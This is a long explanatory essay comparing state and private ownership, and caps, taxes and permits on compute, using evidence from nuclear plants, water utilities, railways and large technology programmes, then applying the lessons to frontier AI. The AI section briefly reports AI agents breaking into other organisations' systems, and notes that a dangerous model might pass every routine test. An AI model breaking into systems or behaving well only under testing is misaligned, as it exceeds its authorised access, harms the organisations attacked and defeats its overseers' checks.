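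A charge works well when harm builds up over many years. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that carbon emissions over five or ten years add only a little to the stock already in the air, so missing one period's target does little damage. Some social effects of AI may accumulate in this way, but the harm from a single disastrous training run would not build up gradually.

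### A cap with tradable permits

A planner can cap total computing without deciding how much each developer may use. It can issue permits for the total and let developers trade them, so that those who value computing most buy permits from the others.

Trading is most useful when developers' costs differ. Suppose five developers share the cut in the second case of the table, and their costs vary independently. By Weitzman's formula for several producers, a charge would now beat fixed individual quotas by $1.6 million, because it would let the developers with the lowest costs make the largest cuts. Tradable permits would do this too, while keeping the total fixed. They would beat the quotas by $3.2 million, making them the best of the three in this example.

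*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a system in which countries would cap the production of compute and robots, sell permits to the highest bidder, and give the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would need a permit before they built anything, so the charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on existing machines. However, ownership of the machines would stay concentrated, and the richest companies could buy most of the permits. AI Futures Project includes roughly this system in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

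*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits weighted by risk, modeled on the European Union's carbon market, which would reward developers for safety work and independent tests. EU regulators issued too many carbon permits at first and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. An AI regulator might not have years to correct the same mistake.

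A planner can also combine caps and taxes. A blog post by felipecalerof, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, recommends a hard cap on the compute a company uses for research, a rising tax on use below the cap, and a separate limit on the size of each training run. The caps would address sudden dangers, while the tax would address gradual ones. In theory, the best combination can't be worse than a cap or a tax alone, but a more complicated system gives companies more rules to exploit and gives officials more to check.

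A total cap also does little to stop a single dangerous run. If the planner issued permits for 100 units and the run needed 20, a rich company could buy 20 permits and go ahead. A planner worried about catastrophe would therefore need the limit on individual runs, or a rule that developers must get approval for the largest ones.

All of these limits count computing, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI output, makes a related objection to taxes on computing operations. A developer that finds a way to produce the same text with half the operations pays half the tax for the same economic effect. Permits would encourage such discoveries, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes them partly for that reason. More efficient models use less electricity, but under a safety limit they would let developers get more capability from the same number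 of permits.

If better methods each year doubled what developers could do with a unit of compute, they could do as much with 100 permits after three years as with 800 today. The planner would have to halve the cap every year just to keep capability constant. It could count chips by inspecting data centres, but developers would know first how much more they could do with each chip, and they would have a reason not to disclose it.

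## Which form of ownership has been safer in other industries?

The best evidence on ownership and safety comes from older industries in which governments and companies have done the same work, because there is no state-run frontier laboratory to study. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts that private owners will cut costs in ways that harm safety wherever a contract can't prevent it. Most studies of power plants, waterworks and railways haven't found this, although few separate the effect of ownership from the effects of other changes.

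There are few good studies. Egan and colleagues searched for research on how privatisation had affected health and safety in wealthy countries since 1945. Only 11 of 13,532 candidates met their standards, according to the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010). The most reliable of the 11 found more stress-related illness among employees after a privatisation that cut jobs. None gave robust evidence that privatisation increased injuries among staff or customers.

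### Nuclear plants that changed hands

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, so they could keep whatever they saved by running a plant more cheaply. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

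Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold with how it changed at the ones they kept. This removes the effect of nationwide trends. For example, if malfunctions fell by 40% at the sold reactors and by 30% at the others, only the difference would count as an effect of the sales. She also allowed for differences in the plants' size and technology.

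She found that safety improved after the sales, even though the plants generated more electricity. Hausman's summary of the research lists declines in fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded more cautiously that safety hadn't deteriorated and had improved in some cases.

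Her explanation is that a safety problem can shut a plant for weeks, during which a competing producer loses its sales. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 above its running costs on every megawatt-hour. A 30-day shutdown would cost the owner $21.6 million. If $1 million of maintenance lowered the chance of such a shutdown by ten percentage points, it would save $2.16 million on average, so the owner would pay for it. A regulated utility that could recover nine-tenths of the loss from its customers would save only $216,000 from the same maintenance, so it would have no financial reason to do it.

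*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) re-examined the evidence on initiating events. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, Lei and Tsai found much smaller and less statistically significant effects. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, they could no longer distinguish the effect from chance. *Comment* (Hausman, 2019) responded to their criticisms in the same issue of the journal, but the size of the improvement remains in dispute. Lei and Tsai's results weaken the case for an improvement, but they don't suggest that the sales made the plants more dangerous.

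Both sides of this exchange mostly studied a change in how owners earned their money, rather than a change from public to private ownership. Most of the sellers were private companies whose prices a regulator controlled, and the buyers were private companies that competed. Some sellers were public, such as the New York Power Authority, which sold two reactors in 2000, but there were too few to show how state ownership affects safety. The studies are better evidence about the choice between a regulated utility and private competition.

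### Do public bodies follow safety rules?

*When Governments Regulate Governments*, a 2015 study by Konisky and Teodoro, directly compares public and private facilities that do similar work under the same American environmental laws. Its sample included 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act, with records from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act, with records from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

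Public facilities broke the rules more often. The table shows the difference after Konisky and Teodoro allowed for factors such as a facility's size, its earlier violations, and local poverty and unemployment.

| Type of violation | Average for all facilities | Difference if public | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act during a year | 11% of facilities | +1 percentage point | 9% |
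| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act during a year | 5% of facilities | +1 percentage point | 20% |
| Drinking-water health violations per year | 0.15 | +0.02 | 14% |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations per year | 0.69 | +0.18 | 29% |

The increases are smaller in absolute terms than the relative figures suggest. For air pollution, the increase is about one more offender in every hundred facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air-pollution analysis to every kind of facility that must report to the federal government, they could no longer distinguish the difference from chance. In an earlier study of drinking water, Wallsten and Kosec (2008) concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro think that study's detailed results are broadly consistent with their own.

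The most persuasive result concerns monitoring violations, such as taking too few water samples or reporting a problem late. A utility may commit a health violation because it has to use a polluted river, which isn't its managers' fault. But managers can still make sure that staff take samples on time.

The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public owners is weaker. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were 20% less likely than private ones to be fined. They were 1% less likely to receive any punitive sanction, and public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement, but chance could explain either of the last two gaps.

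These figures also count violations, some of which, such as late reports, may harm nobody. Public facilities may work in harder conditions too, because governments often provide services where no company wants to. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against treating the findings as a simple argument for privatisation, which he said can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure.

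### Why is it hard for a government to regulate itself?

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation begins with the cost of obeying a rule. A private utility can ask its price regulator to let it charge customers for a new filter. A public manager buying the same filter at the same cost needs elected officials to approve the money, which is politically risky because voters may object to higher water bills.

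A public body also has less to lose by breaking the rule. Regulators are less likely to punish it, and it has no shareholders or competitors to worry about. Suppose the filter costs $1 million and the fine for not having one is $3 million. A company with a 50% chance of paying the fine expects to lose $1.5 million, so it buys the filter. A public utility might have only a 40% chance of paying, for an expected loss of $1.2 million. If its managers count the political trouble of buying the filter as another $300,000, they compare $1.3 million with $1.2 million and don't buy it.

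Regulators have reasons to be lenient with public bodies. A fine on a public body takes money from the same people the rule protects. Regulators can't realistically threaten to close a town's only waterworks, and Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Regulators may also sympathise with fellow public servants, or expect them to get a penalty overturned.

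The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer, resisted two environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative and court decisions, but Congress then passed a law exempting the dam. In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

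That goes further than the figures justify, since most public facilities in Konisky and Teodoro's sample complied with the air-pollution rules in a typical year. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, suggest that governments could improve compliance while keeping facilities public by subsidising the cost of obeying the rules, appointing stronger leaders to the regulated bodies, or changing the regulators' incentives.

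### Water and child deaths in Argentina

Argentina provides some of the best evidence on how privatisation affects people's health. During the 1990s it privatised local water companies serving about 30% of its municipalities. *Water for Life*, a 2005 study by Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, compared child deaths in municipalities that privatised at different times with those in municipalities that never did.

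Child mortality fell by 8% where water services were privatized, and by 26% in the poorest of those areas. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell, as one would expect if the water had improved, but deaths from causes unrelated to water didn't. This makes it less likely that better hospitals or rising incomes explain the result.

The study involves a larger change in ownership than the nuclear sales did, because the state had owned many of the water companies. But the state companies had invested very little, and the new operators repaired and extended the pipes, so a well-funded state company might have achieved much the same. The largest contract, for Buenos Aires, broke down after the government froze water prices during an economic crisis, and Argentina returned that service to state ownership in 2006.

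Clean water is also easier to specify in a contract than AI safety, because an official can count the homes a company has connected and test their tap water. The people at risk from unsafe water are the company's own customers, not outsiders.

### British and Japanese railways

Many people in Britain expected rail privatisation to cause deaths. From April 1994 the government split British Rail, the state operator, into about 100 organisations and sold them. Critics feared that the new companies would lack experience and that safety information would get lost between them.

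*Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) estimates how many accidents British Rail would have had if it had survived. Accidents per kilometre travelled had been falling for 27 years, and Evans assumed they would have kept falling at the same rate. The table compares this estimate with the actual accidents in roughly the first ten years after privatisation.

| Type of accident | Expected on British Rail's trend | Actual |
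|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as someone struck by a train | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly without deaths | 1,146 | 915 |

There were fewer accidents of every type than expected. The gaps in the first and last rows are too large to plausibly be due to chance, though Evans doesn't claim that privatisation caused them.

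The data are much less informative about fatal train accidents, the kind people feared most. There were only nine, too few to rule out that privatisation raised the true rate by about three-quarters or lowered it sharply. They killed 59 people, compared with an expected 40 or so, and 31 of those deaths came from one collision, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999.

Critics reply by examining individual crashes. The journalist Christian Wolmar argued that neither Ladbroke Grove nor a derailment at Hatfield in 2000 would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible but says nobody can prove it. He adds that British Rail might have had other accidents that the private companies avoided, and nobody can identify those because they didn't happen.

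Evans later used the same method for Japan, which broke up and privatised its national railway in 1987. Accidents then fell slightly faster than expected from the earlier trend, but the difference could be chance. His figures count every train accident equally, so the 2005 Amagasaki derailment, which killed 107 people, has the same weight as one that hurt nobody.

Other changes may have mattered more than ownership. British regulations required railways to install a system that automatically brakes a train if it passes a red signal. Trains passing red signals had caused about four fatal accidents a decade, but they caused none in the ten years after the Ladbroke Grove crash. In a later paper, Evans reports a long-term fall in expected deaths from train collisions, derailments and overruns. The fall continued while the tracks passed from a private company to a non-profit one, which the government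 later reclassified as part of the public sector.

### Can the owner afford to be careful?

Safety can suffer when private owners run short of money. American railways were losing business in the 1960s and spent too little on their tracks, just as heavier freight wagons came into use. Derailments caused by broken rails rose sharply. Congress later let the railways set their own prices, and their finances recovered.

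OECD research on the railways cites two studies of what followed. Ian Savage found that deaths fell among staff, trespassers and people at level crossings. He attributes this partly to higher profits, which gave the railways money to invest, and partly to a stronger federal regulator, which made sure they invested it. The government also paid to make level crossings safer. Clarke and Loeb examined deaths from 1976 to 1992 and also suspected that higher profits had helped.

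In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose looked for the same connection in 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. Airlines short of money may have skimped on maintenance or training, or bad management may have caused both the poor profits and the poor safety, although Rose tried to allow for other differences between airlines.

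A private owner may neglect safety to increase its profit, but these results suggest that it may neglect safety even more when it has no profit to spend. Public owners have the same problem when politicians refuse to fund repairs, as happened to Argentina's water companies before privatisation.

### Who checks the owner?

The two worst nuclear accidents happened under different forms of ownership. The Soviet state designed, owned and operated the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and it employed the inspectors. Engineers had discovered three years earlier that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The authorities kept reactors of this type running without fixing the fault, and the inspectors lacked the independence to stop them.

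Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima plant, was a private company. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand. The company put off building new defences, and a tsunami of about that size struck in March 2011. The safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulator and the company.

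The two disasters show that both state and private owners can overpower a weak regulator, but two cases are too few to show which form of ownership is safer. The United States also once had a single body promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from it. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission both jobs in 1954, according to *Book Review*, an essay on the history of nuclear safety, and split the commission twenty years later.

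Some evidence suggests that tougher scrutiny improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that US reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. Intervention by state governments was one source of delay. Licensing took 9% longer where state involvement was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher.

The link between long reviews and safety held when the study controlled for many other differences between reactors, but it's still a correlation. Reviewers may have found and fixed faults, or the wait may have given owners time to train their staff. The delay was also expensive, so the result doesn't mean that every extra month of review was worthwhile.

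Privatisation often brought stronger regulation, which makes the railway results harder to interpret. Britain's Railway Inspectorate had about 35 staff during the 1980s and about 70 just before privatisation, partly because the government was preparing for it. If the extra inspectors reduced accidents, they might have done the same on a state railway. The same problem affects much of the research on transport. A review by Rune Elvik covered 25 studies and found no sign that deregulation had made transport less safe, but governments usually kept their safety rules when they removed economic ones.

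### What an accident costs the operator

The prospect of losing sales may have made nuclear operators more careful, but it can also discourage an owner from stopping work as a precaution. Managers at Railtrack, the private company that owned Britain's tracks, knew about a faulty rail for months before the Hatfield derailment, which killed four people. According to The Independent's *Who on earth would want to run the trains after this?*, they were reluctant to close the line to replace the rail. A closure would have obliged Railtrack to compensate the train companies.

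After the rail broke in October 2000, Railtrack had to slow trains across the country while it checked for similar faults, and the company collapsed about a year later. The accident cost it far more than a planned closure would have. An owner with a lot to lose can still take too little care if its managers think an accident is unlikely.

Hausman thinks her result for nuclear power depends on having a regulator strong enough to shut an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could save on maintenance and keep the plant running. She also warns that owners may neglect repairs at a plant that is about to close, because they have few future profits there to protect.

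In the largest accidents, an owner loses only part of what the public loses. The US Price-Anderson Act limits how much nuclear companies must pay. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the cover the act then required at about $660 million. Japan had no such limit, so Tokyo Electric Power legally owed everything its victims could claim. It couldn't pay, and in 2012 the government took majority control in return for rescuing it. Unlimited liability didn't solve the problem Shavell described, where losses exceed a company's assets.

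### What carries over to AI?

Independent regulation is the easiest of these lessons to apply. Congress could keep an AI safety regulator separate from the departments that promote the industry or buy its models, and give it the power to halt a training run. A state laboratory would need such a regulator at least as much as a private one. If Konisky and Teodoro's pattern held for AI, the state laboratory would be somewhat more likely to miss a required test and less likely to be penalized for it. And if the armed forces depended on the laboratory, the regulator would be unable, in practice, to close it.

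Congress could make a state-owned laboratory easier to regulate by setting aside money for safety work, so that its managers don't have to ask for it each year. It could also require the regulator to publish every violation, since a public report could embarrass the officials responsible, while a fine would mainly move public money around.

The financial comparison is harder to judge. OpenAI is making large losses, as the American railways did in the 1960s, but it has investors willing to cover them. If those investors left, its position would be closer to that of the railways. A developer trying to survive might cut its safety work first, as Hausman fears the owner of a closing plant would. The evidence from railways and airlines would then give Schneier and Sanders another argument for a takeover, provided Congress would pay for the safety work.

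An AI developer also loses less than a reactor owner when something goes wrong. A reactor that malfunctions stops earning money at once. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI could still sell its existing products. If a regulator could suspend a product after a serious incident, developers would have a stronger reason to prevent one. They might also have a reason to hide incidents, so the penalty for concealment would have to be harsher than suspension.

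Researchers would struggle to repeat any of these studies for AI. Evans could divide accidents by the distance trains travelled, using official records that went back decades. AI has no agreed list of accidents and no obvious equivalent of a train-kilometre. Incident reports can also mislead, because, as Elvik notes, a transport operator that reports many incidents may be paying more attention to safety. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, and a company that had the same problem but didn't disclose it would look safer.

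Frontier AI also changes too quickly for Evans's method. He could extend British Rail's trend because trains improved gradually. The nuclear studies concern reactors designed decades earlier, so the new owners mainly affected how well staff ran and maintained them. A frontier developer builds a new system every few months, and how it designs each one may matter more than how carefully it operates the previous one.

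Water inspectors have legal limits for contaminants and reliable ways to measure them, but no comparable limit exists for deception in an AI model. Early nuclear regulators are a closer comparison, because they had no history of accidents to learn from. They imagined the worst accident that could realistically happen and asked designers to prove a reactor would withstand it. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would miss any danger nobody had thought of.

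Even older industries provide little evidence about catastrophes. Suppose one form of ownership leads to a disaster once every 1,000 years of reactor operation, and another leads to two. Researchers who studied 100 reactors for ten years would expect one disaster under the first form and two under the second. But they would have a 37% chance of seeing none under the first and a 14% chance of seeing none under the second, so they could easily miss a doubling of the risk. Hausman assumes that minor failures are a guide to the risk of major ones. That is reasonable for reactors, where disasters often begin with ordinary malfunctions, but a dangerous AI system might behave well in every routine test.

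None of these studies covers an industry in which companies race to build the most powerful system. A reactor that closes for a month of repairs loses a month of sales but can then sell electricity at the same price as everyone else, whereas an AI developer that pauses for a month may lose the lead to a rival. Hausman's findings suggest that price competition needn't make private owners careless, but they don't show how owners would behave if each repair could put them permanently behind.

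## Which form of ownership has built faster and cheaper in other industries?

Most of the good statistics on ownership are about running existing services, which is a different job from creating a new technology. For example, an electricity company can compare a reactor's output before and after a change of owner. But nobody can repeat the Manhattan Project under private ownership, so the evidence on new technologies comes mainly from case histories.

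### Running what already exists

The American nuclear reactors that were sold around 2000 became more productive. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that the sales and the mergers that followed were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, enough to take a reactor from 80% of its capacity to 88%. The rise came mainly from shorter shutdowns. Davis and Wolfram valued the extra electricity at $2.5 billion a year. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (Karney, 2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed the gain in output. Safety doesn't seem to have suffered, as Lei and Tsai found at most a small effect on it.

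The new owners had the same incentive Hausman described for safety, because they lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011) estimates that each extra hour of running a typical plant earned about $120,000 in profit. Most of the previous owners were also private companies, so the gain came from making owners depend on income from the electricity they sold. A government could require the same of a company it owned.

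*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) extended the analysis to nearly all the world's reactors. It found large improvements from similar reforms in the United States and Canada, but modest ones or none elsewhere. Government-owned reactors in North America improved too. Their availability, the share of maximum output they could supply, rose by about 11 percentage points once they were separate from the grid business and selling power in a competitive market. Benson calls his results preliminary, and his first attempts to account for why some places reformed and others didn't gave smaller effects, possibly zero.

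His comparison of countries also gives little support to a simple ranking of ownership types. Between 2009 and 2018, average reactor availability was 91% in the United States, 89% in China, where state companies own the reactors, and 75% in Britain, which opened its electricity market early. The unusual design of Britain's reactors probably explains part of its low figure.

*From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001), a survey of research from around the world, concluded that private companies across industries were more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. State companies almost always became more efficient after governments sold them. One of the stronger studies in the survey, of 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983, estimates that moving from full state ownership to full private ownership would raise annual productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage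 points in the long run, making productivity 17% to 22% higher after ten years. Selling only part of an airline made little difference.

The Paris and New York stock exchanges helped pay for the survey, and exchanges do more business when governments sell companies through them. Still, the survey includes results that don't favour privatisation. Polish state companies improved in the three years after the reforms of January 1990 without being sold, mostly because the government stopped promising to rescue them and banks became stricter about lending. Megginson and Netter also found little evidence on how privatisation affects customers. Because governments usually change other laws when they sell companies, no study can completely isolate the effect of the sale.

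For local services, however, Bel, Fageda and Warner (2010), in *Is private production of public services cheaper than public production?*, combined the statistical studies of water supply and waste collection and found no systematic evidence that private production costs less. This is surprising for waste collection, which Hart, Shleifer and Vishny considered a clear case for private contractors. An earlier version of the paper (Bel i Queralt, Fageda and Warner, 2009) advises governments to pay more attention to competition and the cost of managing contracts than to who does the work.

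Competition may explain why the two reviews differ. Households can't switch water mains the way passengers can switch airlines. Megginson and Netter note that economic theory predicts the largest gains from privatisation where companies can compete. On that reasoning, AI companies that sell to businesses and the public resemble airlines more than waterworks, at least while several of them survive.

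### Governments that paid for everything

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a government creating a new technology quickly. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and his organisation tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's prices, which was four times the amount itemised in the plan President Roosevelt approved in December 1942.

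The government owned the Manhattan Project's plants, but private companies built and ran most of them. DuPont ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The government had agreed to cover the contractors' costs, so taxpayers would have lost the money if the bomb had failed. More than 80% of the spending went to Hanford and Oak Ridge. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, received about 4%.

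Groves paid for several ways of producing the bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would work. He ended up using three methods of enriching uranium one after another, as well as making plutonium. No companies competed to sell the government a bomb, but funding several methods was close to Arrow's advice to begin with a variety of approaches. Only a government at war would have paid for it on that scale.

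Fear of a German bomb motivated the Manhattan Project. Germany had its own state-funded atomic project, but it never built a working reactor, so state ownership alone can't explain the American success. The United States had far more money and industry than Germany, and its factories were out of reach of enemy bombers.

France's reactor programme took much longer and built much more. In March 1974, after oil prices soared, Pierre Messmer's government decided to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, ordered one main type of reactor in large batches. By the end of 1999 it had connected 58 of them to the grid, including a few ordered before the plan. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8% in 1974 to about 75% in 1990.

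France's national audit office later put the cost of building the 58 reactors at about €96 billion in 2010 prices. EDF borrowed much of the money with state backing and recovered it from customers. A mainly private company, Framatome, built the reactors from an American design under licence. It had a domestic rival until 1975, when EDF cancelled its orders for the rival's design. After that, EDF gave up competition between suppliers so that it could build from nearly the same plans each time, with crews moving from one site to the next.

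American owners, both public and private, did much worse in those years. Electricity companies cancelled about as many reactors as they finished. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public body, started five reactors, completed one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

EDF later lost its advantage. In 2007 it began a reactor of a new design at Flamanville, which it expected to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. The reactor first supplied the grid in December 2024, and EDF put its cost at €13.2 billion in 2015 prices. The state owned most of EDF throughout, but by 2007 the company hadn't started a reactor for many years, and it was building only one of this design.

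France also lost its lead over America in running reactors reliably. Benson cites research from 1993 that attributed this lead to standard designs and a single national company that could pass lessons between sites. From 2009 to 2018, French reactors were available only 75% of the time on average. An organisation that builds quickly may not be the best one to run what it has built.

### Two ways to buy a rocket

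NASA, the US space agency, has recently used two different kinds of contract. In 2006 it started a programme to help companies develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA paid a company a fixed amount for each agreed milestone it reached, such as a design review or a test flight. The companies had to find the rest of the money, but they owned the spacecraft and could sell flights to other customers.

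NASA paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital Sciences $288 million, and each company added a larger sum from other sources. SpaceX's capsule reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital's followed in September 2013. Both were years late, but under this kind of contract the companies paid for most of the delay. NASA would have paid for it under a contract that covers all costs. NASA estimated that it would have spent about $4 billion developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in its traditional way. SpaceX reported spending about $400 million, including the cost of an earlier, smaller rocket.

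The milestones also limited NASA's losses. NASA had originally chosen Rocketplane Kistler alongside SpaceX. When Rocketplane Kistler couldn't raise enough private money, NASA ended the agreement after paying $32 million and replaced the company with Orbital.

NASA kept the traditional method for its own heavy rocket, the Space Launch System. It owned the design and paid Boeing and other contractors their costs plus a fee. Congress ordered the rocket in 2010 and wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022, after NASA had spent more than $20 billion on it. NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first few rockets would cost $2.2 billion to build.

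Falcon 9 is much smaller than that rocket, so SpaceX's Falcon Heavy is a closer comparison. It first flew in 2018 and can lift about two-thirds as much into a low orbit. The company says it spent a little over $500 million of its own money developing it. But SpaceX built it largely from Falcon 9 parts, which NASA had helped to pay for, and didn't design it around carrying astronauts to the Moon.

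The two programmes also had different political purposes. Members of Congress wanted the heavy rocket to preserve jobs and suppliers left over from the space shuttle, and it did. The comparison suggests that a buyer gets better value when it fixes the price and can turn to another supplier. It doesn't show that companies are better than governments at engineering, because private companies built both rockets.

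### A public project and a private rival

The Human Genome Project is a rare case of a public body and a company working on the same problem at the same time. Governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded the public project, which began in 1990 with a plan to spend $3 billion over 15 years. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and an equipment maker set up Celera, a company that promised to finish within three years for about $300 million using a faster method.

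The public project soon brought its target forward by two years, to 2003, and planned a rough draft before then. The two sides announced drafts together in June 2000. The public project published a nearly complete sequence in April 2003, at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 prices.

Celera looks much cheaper partly because it could use the public project's data, which public laboratories released within a day, and partly because the public budget also paid for maps of the genome, better methods and work on other species. Celera's parent company also sold sequencing machines to the public laboratories, so it profited from both sides of the race, much as cloud companies do in AI.

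Celera's investors bore its risk, and the company sold access to its data to recover their money, while the public project put its data in the public domain. Williams explains in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that Celera could restrict, for up to two years, the use of a gene it had sequenced first, until the public project sequenced the same gene. She compared these genes with others and found that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, and that the effect persisted after the rights had ended.

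Williams (2013) compares research on Celera's genes with the research that would have been done if they had always been in the public domain. She doesn't estimate how long researchers would have waited for the genes if Celera hadn't existed. Suppose Celera makes a gene available a year early, but its rights permanently reduce research on that gene from 10 studies a year to 7.5. After two years, researchers have produced 15 studies instead of the 10 they would have produced without Celera. After four years the totals are equal, at 30, and after ten years they have produced 75 instead of 90.

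A government could pay a company to publish its data, to try to get the early benefit without the later drawback. In the genome race, the public project partly achieved this by continuing its own work. If it had stopped when Celera appeared, researchers might have had to pay Celera for much longer.

### A private monopoly's laboratory

AT&T's Bell Labs is the strongest example of a private company creating new technology without much competition. Its researchers demonstrated the transistor in December 1947 and produced a practical solar cell in 1954. AT&T's regulated monopoly helped fund this work, so telephone customers bore most of the risk through their bills, while AT&T owned the patents.

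In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-approved agreement that let AT&T keep its telephone monopoly but required it to license all its existing patents royalty-free.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies. They found a lasting increase in innovation after the decree, but only outside telecommunications. In the 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that inventions building on Bell's patents increased by 17%, and found that young and small companies produced most of the increase.

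Free access to Bell's patents probably did little for telecommunications because AT&T still controlled the network. A company could use the patents to make a better telephone, but AT&T generally didn't let customers connect other companies' equipment to its lines until regulators forced it to in 1968. Arrow's replacement effect may also have mattered, since AT&T had little to gain from inventions that replaced its own profitable equipment.

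The decree applied to patents that already existed. A company that expected more such decrees might spend less on research or keep more discoveries secret. The government also helped the transistor industry by buying its products. In the early 1960s, few private customers would pay the price of the first integrated circuits, which put several transistors on one chip, and the armed forces and the space programme bought nearly all of them.

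### Is there a common pattern?

The table includes the failed or slower counterpart where a case had one.

| Programme | Who paid | Who owned the result | Who bore most of the risk | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US taxpayers | The US government | The US government | Germany, but no rival supplier |
| French reactors | EDF, through loans and customers' bills | EDF, a state company | The state and electricity customers | None at home after 1975 |
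| NASA cargo programme | NASA and the companies | The companies | The companies, beyond NASA's fixed payments | Two suppliers |
| NASA's heavy rocket | US taxpayers | NASA | NASA | No rival for the contract |
| Human Genome Project | Governments and a charity | Nobody, since the data were public | Governments and a charity | Celera |
| Celera | Investors | Celera, until public data replaced its own | Investors | The public project |
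| Bell Labs | Mainly telephone customers | AT&T, with free licences to existing patents from 1956 | Mainly telephone customers | Little in telephone service |

Public money, or customers who couldn't leave, supported every successful programme here. Celera's investors took a real risk, but only after the public project had worked on the problem for eight years. The state less often owned the finished technology, and even when it did, it relied heavily on private builders.

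Competition helped in the cargo programme and probably in the genome race. NASA's heavy rocket was also publicly funded and privately built, but it had no rival and no fixed price, and it was slow and expensive to build. This fits the idea that governments get the best results by paying several private companies to compete.

France is an exception, because EDF built reactors quickly after it stopped using competing suppliers. One explanation is that France already had a design that worked and needed dozens of copies. Competition is most useful while the best design is still unknown, and after that builders gain more from repetition. Flamanville, where the state paid for a new design and built only one, supports this explanation. But a few cases can support several explanations, and French officials also faced less opposition from courts and local governments than American builders did.

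The cases also differ in how much harm a bad choice could do. NASA could lose $32 million on a failed company and replace it. If EDF had chosen a seriously flawed design, most of France's electricity would have depended on it.

### The projects nobody remembers

All the cases above are well known because they succeeded or failed dramatically. People rarely cite the many projects that governments or companies quietly dropped, which makes it easy to misjudge how often each kind of owner succeeds.

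Counting famous successes can make companies look better than governments just because they attempted more projects. Suppose a government starts 20 ambitious projects and 4 succeed, while private companies start 200 and 20 succeed. The companies have five times as many successes, but they succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 20% for the government. Comparing these rates would still be unfair if the companies had attempted harder projects.

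Remembering failures can mislead people too. Cancelled government projects lead to audits and angry speeches in Congress, while most failed start-ups are remembered mainly by their investors. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993 after the United States had spent about $2 billion on it. A few private failures are also large enough to be remembered. Iridium, a private satellite telephone network, went bankrupt in 1999 after its backers had spent about $5 billion.

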